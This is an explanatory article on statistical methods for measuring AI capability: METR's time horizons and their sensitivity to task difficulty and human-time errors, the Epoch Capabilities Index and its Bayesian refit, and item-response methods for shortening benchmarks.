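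If tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, "the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time" can mean two things. Moss calls the 80% horizon "typical" if it refers to a task of average difficulty for its length, and "marginal" if it refers to a task picked at random from those of that length. The marginal horizon is the relevant one for someone who knows only how long a task takes people.

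To see why the marginal horizon is shorter, suppose half of all one-hour tasks have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of 2, so the average is 0. The Rasch model then predicts the following success rates for systems of different abilities.

| Ability | Difficulty −2 | Difficulty 2 | Average of the two | A task of difficulty 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% | 2% | 26% | 12% |
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
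| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 88% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 94% | 98% |

The system with ability 2 has an 88% chance of passing a task of average difficulty but passes only 74% of the tasks. An easier task can raise its chance by at most 12 points. Here the easier task raises it by 10, while the harder task lowers it by 38. Below 50%, the reverse is true, and the average is higher than the typical value. At exactly 50%, the gains and losses cancel, so the typical and marginal 50% horizons are the same.

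Averaging over difficulty therefore pulls every success probability toward 50%, which flattens the curve. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, a standard approximation is:

average P(pass) ≈ logistic((ability − average difficulty)/√(1 + 0.39s²))

The result is close to another logistic curve with a shallower slope. With s = 2, the square root is 1.6, so a system's ability must exceed the average difficulty by 1.6 times as much to reach 80%. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit for each unit of the natural logarithm of human time, and a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Its typical 80% horizon is then 3 hours, and its marginal 80% horizon is about 80 minutes.

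### Are METR's 80% horizons ten times too long?

Moss claimed that METR's 80% horizons overstate current capability by roughly a factor of ten, because METR ignores how much equally long tasks differ in difficulty and so describes a task of typical difficulty. The estimates from the post and the discussion under it are given below.

| System | Moss, typical | METR | Moss, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
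| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 minutes | 42 minutes | 5 minutes |

A METR researcher replied that the method is closer to marginal. When METR fits its curve, the data near one hour include every attempt at every task of about that length, whether the task is easy or hard for AI. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so its method cannot produce a typical horizon. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, added that a model without random terms should absorb the spread in difficulty into the shape of its curve. The approximation above supports him, because the averaged curve is still nearly logistic and METR's fitted curve can take the shallower slope.

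Moss then accepted that the statement about METR's method had been wrong, but still doubted that a method could estimate the marginal horizon without explicitly averaging over random terms. That doubt seems too strong, because METR's curve is an estimate of the average over tasks, even if it may have the wrong shape and failures on very short tasks may lower its 80% point.

Barry had built a Bayesian model that also averages over the spread in difficulty. For recent leading systems, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, though mostly within the range of uncertainty. Two models meant to estimate the same quantity therefore gave results well over a factor of ten apart, one above METR's and one below.

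Barry guessed that Moss's random term includes errors in the human times. When a researcher's estimate is far off, the task looks unusually hard or easy for its length. Barry treated tasks with estimated times separately and defined the horizon only for tasks with measured times. This definition suits questions about what systems can do on tasks of known length, but a manager who has to guess how long a job would take before giving it to an AI system also faces the risk that the guess is wrong.

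This can explain why Barry's horizons are longer than METR's, but not why Moss's are so much shorter, since METR's curve also includes the tasks with estimated times. If METR's 80% horizon of 42 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 were eight times too long, the system should have passed clearly fewer than 80% of the tasks around that length, and METR's curve would have to fit those results badly. A more likely problem is that Moss uses the same spread of difficulty for tasks of every length, from seconds to a working day. Moss also said that 80% horizons currently depend mostly on the prior, and the disagreement between the two Bayesian models is good evidence for that.

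### A stretch where longer tasks are hardly harder

Moss and METR both assume that average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption in October 2026. They refitted the results of 26 systems on METR's 228 tasks, replacing the line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces. Their simpler model is:

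P(pass) = logistic(ability − slope × f(log human time))

The spline f converts human time into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian required that f never decrease as human time increases, and they used the same f and the same slope for all systems. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate spline to each system, which left little data for each one.

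Their second model adds a random term for each task and another for each task family, and lets the spread of both vary with task length. It also uses a beta-binomial distribution for repeated attempts. When one system attempted the same task repeatedly, the results were all passes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent given the time the task takes humans.

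The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

Suppose difficulty rose by only 0.2 units between 3 and 30 minutes, with a slope of 1. A system that gained 0.2 units of ability would improve its odds of success on each task by just 22%, but its 50% horizon could rise from 3 minutes to 30. Small amounts of luck also change the horizon a lot where difficulty rises this slowly. For the six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, the new statistical models changed the estimates substantially and moved some outside METR's original 95% intervals.

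All of the evidence for the flat stretch comes from METR's task suite. Another suite might have no flat stretch, or have one at different task lengths.

### Testing the horizons on unseen tasks

A spline can fit noise in the data, so Nguyen and Fithian checked their models on tasks left out of the fit. They split the 79 task families into five groups, predicted the results in each group from the other four, and compared these predictions with those from a version of METR's logistic curve that uses a common slope. They chose that version because it had beaten METR's standard curve on 11 of their 12 measures.

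Some of those measures score the horizon itself. For an 80% horizon, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and each pass on a longer task adds 0.2. If the system's true chance of success at some length is p, the average penalty per attempt is 0.8 × (1 − p) when the horizon is longer than that length and 0.2 × p when it is shorter. The first penalty is smaller exactly when p is above 80%, so the total penalty is lowest on average when the horizon is the length at which the true success rate crosses 80%.

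Both new models scored better than the common-slope curve on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from the middle of the range, where the flat stretch matters. For most individual systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

For the strongest systems, all three curves were nearly the same, so the spread in difficulty is probably not a reason to cut their 80% horizons by anything close to a factor of ten. The second model averages over random differences between tasks, as Moss said a marginal horizon requires. If ignoring those differences made METR's horizons ten times too long, the second model's curve should have fallen far below the simple logistic one.

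### Checking what a horizon measures

Nguyen and Fithian also ask when it makes sense to express ability in minutes. This is a question of construct validity, or how well a score measures the capability it is supposed to measure. They list five conditions and assume the first three: the tasks represent real work, one ability per model and one difficulty per task describe the results well enough, and human time has a clear meaning and can be measured. They provide plots for checking the other two, which are that human time predicts difficulty for AI and that equal steps in time correspond to similar steps in difficulty.

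One plot shows each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, with the spline drawn through the points. Nguyen and Fithian compare the spline with a reference line for the case where human time explains exactly half of the variation in difficulty. Human time is a reasonable guide to difficulty where the spline is at least as steep as the line. On METR's tasks, it is a good guide overall but a poor one for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

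The other plot shows estimated success rates on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, instead of horizons, with systems ordered by release date. The curves for different lengths should be well apart if human time predicts difficulty, but those for 4 and 15 minutes nearly coincide. A rise in horizon from 4 to 15 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement on tasks of every length than the chart of horizons suggests.

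The same checks could rule out time horizons in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's earlier attempt to extend the method to video understanding, where human time was only weakly related to AI success, and to a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A system can still have a meaningful ability on such tasks, but minutes of human work would be the wrong unit for measuring it.

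### How wrong the human times are

Errors in the human times can make tasks look more varied than they are. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, METR, 2026) estimates these errors by comparing the times of people who completed the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with measured times where both existed. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of a task's "true" time, and about 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. Averaging the times of four successful people should bring 80% of the averages within a factor of about 1.6.

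These figures make Barry's guess about Moss's model plausible. For a task with an estimated time, error in the estimate would account for nearly half of the variance that Moss attributes to the task. For a task that two people completed, error in the measured time would account for about an eighth. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of METR's tasks rely on an expert's estimate instead of measured times.

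Random errors in the human times affect 50% and 80% horizons differently. Suppose a system has a true 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1, so it passes 80% of two-hour tasks. If every recorded time is wrong by a factor of 4, too high or too low equally often, then half the tasks recorded as two hours really take half an hour, and the system passes 94% of them. The other half take eight hours, and it passes 50% of those. Its overall pass rate on tasks recorded as two hours is 72%, so its measured 80% horizon is shorter than two hours. Timing errors thus cause the same flattening as real differences in difficulty.

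At a recorded time of eight hours, the mixture consists of two-hour tasks, with an 80% pass rate, and 32-hour tasks, with a 20% pass rate. The average is 50%, so the 50% horizon does not change. This average holds only if the suite contains 32-hour tasks. METR's suite stops at about 30 hours, so a very long recorded time is more likely to belong to a shorter task that someone overestimated. If a task recorded as 32 hours really takes eight, the system passes it 50% of the time instead of 20%, and the fitted 50% horizon goes up. This mainly affects the strongest systems, because only their horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

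### Removing the error by adding more

METR cannot look up the true times, so it used a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation) to estimate the horizons it would get if the recorded human times had no error. It added random error to those times, resembling the error it estimated was already there, and refitted the curves on 200 such datasets for each amount of added error. It then extended the trend in the horizons backward, past the real data, to the point of no error.

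Based on the fitted trend, adding as much error as the data already contain would lengthen Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about 57%. Dividing the measured 12 hours by 1.57 gives a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. METR repeated the correction with other curves.

| Curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (standard) | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 76 min | +9% |
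| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 85 min | +11% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 74 min | +9% |
| Logistic, common slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 90 min | −6% |

Before the correction, the four 50% horizons ranged from 8.4 to 12 hours, and afterward they were within about an hour of one another. Much of the disagreement between the curves thus seems to arise because errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks affect them differently. The curve with a common slope changed least, probably because passes on a few tasks with overestimated lengths cannot flatten one system's curve when all the systems share a slope. It had also predicted results on unseen tasks best.

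METR warns against relying on the exact figures. In some simulated datasets with that much added error, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 did not change, while in others it more than doubled. The correction also depends on extrapolating this noisy trend beyond the data. METR says the right reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. For systems before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction changed 50% horizons little but raised 80% horizons fairly consistently.

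A cruder check is to cap all human times at 8 hours. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10–15%. Some horizons were still above 8 hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated human times cannot be the main reason the horizons are long.

### People who failed

SIMEX corrects for errors that are equally likely to go in either direction, but the human times may also be systematically too short, because METR averages only the successful attempts. Suppose one person finishes a task in an hour, another takes four hours, and two more give up after six. METR records two hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. If the people who gave up would have needed at least six hours each, the geometric mean for all four would be at least about 3.5 hours, and a system that passes the task should get credit for a longer task than METR records.

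ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, carrying uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR (2026) says in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that it left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Someone who quits out of boredom after six hours provides little evidence about how long the task takes. The right adjustment depends on how many failures were of this kind, so it is probably between zero and ErnestScribbler's figures.

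The choice of people matters at least as much. METR notes that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it recruits. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

An error that multiplies all the human times by the same number does little harm to comparisons between systems. METR's curve depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the task time, so if every time doubles, every horizon doubles and the horizons stay in the same proportions. Errors that grow with difficulty are worse. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the easy ones, and the horizons of strong systems are too short relative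 to those of weak ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

### Abilities hold up better than hours

The relative positions of the systems depend little on which of these models is used. Nguyen and Fithian's second model estimates an ability for each system before the spline converts it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's own horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. This is a closer match than the same model's horizons achieve. METR's chart therefore shows ability well, and its weakness is the conversion to human time. Errors in the human times also have little effect on the growth rate, which changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations.

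The hours themselves are much less certain. METR's noise correction lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and also leaving out the public tasks lowers it to between 5.1 and 5.6 hours, depending on the curve. That is around the bottom of the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra reported. Counting failed human attempts raises the estimate. If ErnestScribbler's adjustment applied in full to the noise-corrected figure, the result would be 10 to 11 hours, close to METR's original estimate. This is a rough combination of two separate analyses, so the near-agreement does not confirm the 12 hours.

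The conversion may be even harder for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a nearly straight line beyond the 30 hours that the suite covers. If the curve flattens again, a small gain in ability could turn a one-week horizon into a one-month horizon. If it steepens, a large gain could barely lengthen the horizon. A straight-line fit would not reveal either change, and the points needed to draw the real curve would be uncertain too, because most of the longest human times are already estimates.

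## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale across many benchmarks

METR's time horizon depends on one suite of tasks, and the strongest systems have nearly outgrown it. Most benchmarks have the same trouble. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, after which evaluators move on to harder ones. A system from 2023 and a system from 2026 may therefore have no test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts them on one scale anyway, using whatever scores exist on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its formula is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in the place of a task:

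expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

As with single tasks, a system should score 50% where its capability equals the difficulty.

### How a shared system links two benchmarks

Suppose one system took only an older benchmark, another took only a newer one, and a third took both.

| System | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark | Fitted capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | – | 0 |
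| Bridge | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Late | – | 73% | 4 |

If both slopes are 1 and the older benchmark's difficulty is 0, Early's 50% gives it a capability of 0, and Bridge's 88% gives it a capability of 2. Bridge scored only 27% on the newer benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be one unit above Bridge's capability, at 3. Late scored 73% on the newer benchmark, so its capability is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The formula predicts that Late would score 98% on the older benchmark and that Early would score 5% on the newer one, although neither system took those tests.

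Early and Late can be compared only through Bridge, which took both benchmarks. If a better scaffold had raised Bridge's score on the newer benchmark to 37%, Late's estimated capability would drop to about 3.5. The estimate also depends on the slopes, and if the newer benchmark had a slope of 2, the same four scores would put Late at 3. Four scores aren't enough to estimate the slopes, so the method needs many systems that took both benchmarks.

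The blog post *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses Epoch's method and adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. It covers about 300 systems and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to an online reference note titled *Epoch AI*. Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's because few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

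### A benchmark treated as one task

Standard item response theory uses pass-or-fail results on individual questions. Evaluators often don't publish those results, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, uses average scores instead. For example, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has roughly 16,000 questions, but the model uses only one score per system, as if the whole benchmark were a single task that gives partial credit.

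This throws away the information about which questions a system passed. Two systems that both score 70% may have failed the same questions or largely different ones. Without that information, nobody can find wrong answer keys by looking for questions that strong systems fail, or check whether the questions within a benchmark measure the same ability. The grouping of questions also affects the fit. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two halves would give it twice the weight. The split would not change a fit to individual questions.

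The slope also has a different meaning for a benchmark, because it partly reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty flattens the curve, as it did for METR's tasks of equal length. The averaged curve may not be logistic. If half of a benchmark's tasks have a difficulty of −4 and half have a difficulty of 4, with slopes of 1, a system of ability −2 scores 44% and a system of ability 2 scores 56%. The averaged curve is nearly level in the middle and steeper on both sides, unlike a logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle.

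### The 2025 fit and its checks

Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there. The data contained 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible system-benchmark pairs had no score. Some scores came from Epoch's own runs, which use a consistent setup. Others came from outside sources that often tested different systems in different scaffolds. Ho and colleagues left out any system with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

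They fitted the model by least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between the actual and predicted scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

The fit explained on average 71% of the variance in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Because these figures were calculated on the same scores used for the fit, they show that one number per system summarizes existing results fairly well, but not that it predicts new ones. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. This pattern was an early sign of a second ability.

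The comparison with METR's time horizons is a more independent check. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the systems with both measurements, and tested it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85. A line based only on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, reached 0.75, and the median across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten systems. Combining benchmarks seems to help, though part of any such correlation arises because newer systems do better on almost everything.

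The difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are less reliable. Ho and colleagues suspect that they are too high, because few systems score well and nearly all the data lie on the flat lower part of the curve. A best score of 2% puts a benchmark's difficulty 3.9/slope above the best system's capability. Scores that low barely constrain the slope, so this distance could be off by a factor of two or more.

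### The Bayesian version

Epoch replaced the fitting method in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, credit the change to Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, the statistician who had built a Bayesian model of METR's data. The new method keeps the same curve but explicitly models how far scores scatter around it.

As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each score is a random draw from a beta distribution whose average is the expected score from the curve. Each benchmark has its own noise level σ, and the scatter shrinks toward the ends of the scale:

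standard deviation = 2σ × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

This gives the beta distribution the parameters α = expected score × κ and β = (1 − expected score) × κ, where κ = 1/(4σ²) − 1. A miss of five points therefore counts more when the expected score is 98% than when it is 50%, whereas under least squares it counted the same.

The formula has the same form as the standard error of a benchmark score, √(p(1 − p)/n), with n = 1/(4σ²). Epoch's prior for the noise level of a typical benchmark is centered on 0.1, which corresponds to an n of 25. At that noise level, a score is as informative as one on 25 independent questions, however many questions the benchmark has. This seems roughly right, because much of the scatter comes from scaffolds and each system's particular strengths, and adding questions of the same kind would not reduce it.

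The priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat. The slopes share a prior whose spread the fit estimates from the data, so a benchmark with few scores gets a slope closer to the typical one. The noise levels work the same way. The model does not use release date, developer or computing power. A system now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, but once it qualifies, all its scores count. A system that scores above 90% on nearly every benchmark would not qualify until evaluators ran it on harder ones.

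Under the old method, Epoch AI got its uncertainty intervals from 500 bootstrap refits. In its data from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Some intervals were very lopsided, such as Qwen3-Max's, which ran from 140.5 to 157.8 around an estimate of 143.8. One likely reason is that a bootstrap can drop or repeat an influential benchmark score, which matters a lot for a system with few scores.

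The new intervals come from the posterior distribution, which Epoch samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The published score is the posterior mean, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents these ranges as better justified than the old ones. The scores hardly changed. Among systems stronger than GPT-4, they moved by about one point on average.

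Epoch can now estimate the probability that one system is more capable than another. Each draw from the posterior contains a capability for every system, so the probability is the share of draws in which the first system's capability is higher. This is better than checking whether two intervals overlap, because some errors affect both systems alike. If a benchmark used to test both is harder than estimated, both systems are more capable than estimated. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

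The new method's beta distribution gives no usable probability to a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

The value Epoch records for a perfect score can change the estimate of a system's capability. If the only evidence is one benchmark with a noise level of 0.1 and a slope of 0.21 per index point, a recorded score of 99.9% fits best when the system's capability is 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If Epoch recorded perfect scores as 99.99%, the best fit would be 23 points. With a slope of 0.08, the same change would add 6 points. A perfect score on 50 questions is compatible with a true success rate as low as 94%, so the data can't justify either choice. In the real fit, the system's scores on other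 benchmarks reduce the effect.

### What a score of 174 means

The zero and unit of the index are conventions, as in any item response model. Epoch rescales every posterior draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. One unit on the original paper's scale equals about 24 index points. The two anchors have no uncertainty interval, although their capabilities are also uncertain. That uncertainty is included in the intervals of all the other systems, because their scores are positions relative to the anchors. Scores above 150 are also extrapolations. If the true gap between the anchors is 10% larger than estimated, a system now at 174 belongs at about 172.

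Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, passing GPT-6 Astra's 169. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were both at 166 in October. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 in the top two.

These numbers change because Epoch refits everything whenever new results arrive. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. A lead of one or two points may disappear in the next update.

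An index value is easier to interpret when the curves convert it into expected scores. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The same formula gives the expected scores at index values of 169 and 174.

| Index value | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
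|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by five index points, which amounts to four percentage points on WeirdML and half a percentage point on ARC-AGI, so most of the evidence for the lead has to come from harder benchmarks.

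*A benchmark is a sensor*, an online post, estimates this loss of precision using a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath places a system at 161.6 ± 0.75 points, while a score of 95% places it at 176 ± 4. The calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level. If the noise instead shrank as scores approached 0% or 100%, as in Epoch's model, the uncertainty at 95% would be about 2.3 times as large as at 50%, rather than about five times.

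Epoch calls the scale linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the statistical model, a ten-point gain anywhere on the scale multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 8 for ARC-AGI and 2.2 for WeirdML. But equal gains need not be equally useful or hard to achieve. Epoch notes that when it launched the index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

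### When the missing scores are not random

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, used simulated data to compare simple averages with a two-parameter model when much of the table is empty. In the most damaging of the four scenarios, eight security products faced six types of attack, and 67% of the cells were filled. A weak product faced only easy attacks, and the best one faced mostly hard attacks. Ranking the products by average score gave a rank correlation of 0.81 with their true order. The second-best product fell to fifth, and the third-best rose to first. The two-parameter model recovered the true order exactly, and its average rank correlation was at least 0.996 in every scenario.

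Kang then varied the share of missing cells and the range of difficulties across 150 combinations. With 70% of the cells missing and the widest range of difficulties, the rank correlation for simple averages fell to 0.24. When the same share of cells was missing at random, the worst value was 0.77. The two-parameter model stayed at 0.993 or above throughout. Sparse data alone therefore make simple averages moderately less accurate, but most of the error comes from giving different systems tests of different difficulty.

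The simulation is good evidence against simple averages but much weaker evidence for the index. Kang generated the data from the same form of two-parameter model that he then fitted, which he acknowledges favors that model. Each filled cell in the security scenario summarized 500 trials, so the data had little noise. The simulation also tested at most 70% missing cells, while about 80% were missing from Ho and colleagues' data.

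A more serious difference is the reason for the gaps. The model can correct for the difficulty of the tests when a system has taken easy ones, but it can't correct for selection when a developer publishes only the results that were unusually good for its system's ability. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1, and a system that should score 50% scores 60%. That result alone would place the system four points too high. If the developer had also published the disappointing results, the errors would tend to cancel.

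Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report. To reduce this bias, it runs systems itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. Some bias remains, and these measures help least for systems with few independent scores.

Differences in setup are another source of error. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has two CORE-Bench scores, 42% and 78%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, two such scores would give index estimates 16 points apart if no other results were available for the model. Epoch also uses each model's best score on each benchmark, so a model tested at many settings has more chances of a lucky result.

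### The choice of benchmarks

The index measures whatever its benchmarks have in common, and Ho and colleagues think their selection of benchmarks leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It leaves out benchmarks that rank systems by head-to-head votes, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

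The choice of benchmarks can decide which system ranks higher. Epoch also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A general index with more software benchmarks might have put Fable 5.1 first. The later 99% probability that Astra is more capable depends on the existing mix of benchmarks and on the assumption that one number is enough to describe capability. It does not mean that Astra is almost certainly the better choice for a buyer who wants a programming assistant.

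Developers can also tune their systems to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far these models are behind the best closed ones. The fit cannot reveal tuning that covers all the benchmarks, because the scores still agree with one another.

A high index value does not guarantee good work outside benchmarks either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six systems tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

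### People on the same scale

In the summer of 2026, a group outside Epoch rebuilt the Bayesian index and added nine human reference levels, from average people to committees of experts, treating each one as another system. A human level on the scale would make the numbers easier to interpret and show when AI systems passed that level.

People and AI systems are hard to place on the same scale because they do well on different tasks. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems show the opposite pattern. A single scale cannot place a person above a system on puzzles and below it on science.

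For the single-scale version, the group left out eight benchmarks that are easy for people, which lowers every human level relative to the AI systems. It also required experts to rank at least as high as skilled generalists, because evaluators had mostly tested ordinary people on the easy benchmarks and experts on the hard ones. The order of those human levels was therefore partly an assumption. The group then moved to a model with four abilities, which avoids forcing people and machines into one order.

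Even on the benchmarks that remain, it is unclear what outscoring an expert means. On WMDP Chemistry, a multiple-choice test about hazardous chemistry, experts scored 43% and the best AI system scored 81%. The group thinks such a lead reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. A chemist who has to look up half the answers may still be much better than the AI system at running an experiment.

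## Shortened and adaptive benchmarks: estimating ability from few tasks

Epoch's index needs scores on several benchmarks, and a single benchmark can have thousands of questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of more than $10,000 to run one language model through HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford. Much of this testing is redundant. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and cites evidence that fewer than 20% of the questions in MMLU and two other well-known benchmarks can nearly reproduce the full results. Item response theory helps explain why so few questions can be enough, and gives evaluators a rule for choosing which ones to keep.

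### How much information a task carries

Suppose an evaluator already knows each task's slope and difficulty from earlier systems and wants only the ability of a new one. Under the two-parameter model, a small rise in ability changes the log-likelihood of one result at the rate

slope × (result − P)

where the result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The best estimate is the ability at which these rates add up to zero over all the tasks taken. As ability rises, P rises too, so the rate falls. How fast it falls is the task's information:

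information = slope² × P × (1 − P)

Information adds up over tasks. If the total is high, the log-likelihood has a sharp peak and only a narrow range of abilities fits the results. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information.

A task with a slope of 1.5 whose difficulty equals the system's ability provides 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.56, units of information. If the task's difficulty is two units below the system's ability, the system passes it 95% of the time, and the information is 1.5² × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.10. A pass on such a task is almost certain, so it hardly changes the estimate. To reduce the standard error to 0.3, the evaluator needs about 20 matched tasks or 110 easy ones.

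| Slope | Information, matched task | Information, task two units too easy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.02 |

Steep tasks give the most information about ability near their own difficulty and the least far from it. Real benchmarks contain both steep and shallow tasks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, and the slopes vary by roughly a factor of ten within each one. Information at a task's own difficulty is proportional to the square of its slope, so the steepest questions provide about a hundred times as much information there as the shallowest.

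Guessing reduces the information a task provides. With a 25% guessing floor, the information from the matched task with slope 1.5 falls from 0.56 to 0.34, so a multiple-choice test needs about two thirds more questions for the same precision.

### Reconstructing the full score

Most users of a benchmark want its familiar percentage, not an ability. A fitted model can supply one, because once it has an ability for the new system, it also has a success probability for every question the system skipped:

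estimated score = (passes on questions taken + sum of P over questions skipped)/number of questions

If a system passes 60 of 100 questions and the statistical model predicts an average pass rate of 72% on the other 900, the estimated score is (60 + 648)/1,000, or 70.8%, with 648 of the 708 passes predicted rather than observed.

Maia Polo and colleagues cut MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100. They fitted a two-parameter model with several abilities per system, grouped questions with similar fitted parameters into 100 clusters, and kept the question nearest the center of each cluster. A new system's results on these questions, weighted by cluster size, give one estimate of its score. The formula above gives a second estimate, and the final method averages the two. For language models released in the few weeks after those used in the fit, the estimates were off by 1.9 percentage points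 on average. For a system that scores 70% on the full benchmark, the raw percentage on 100 random questions would be off by about 3.7 points on average.

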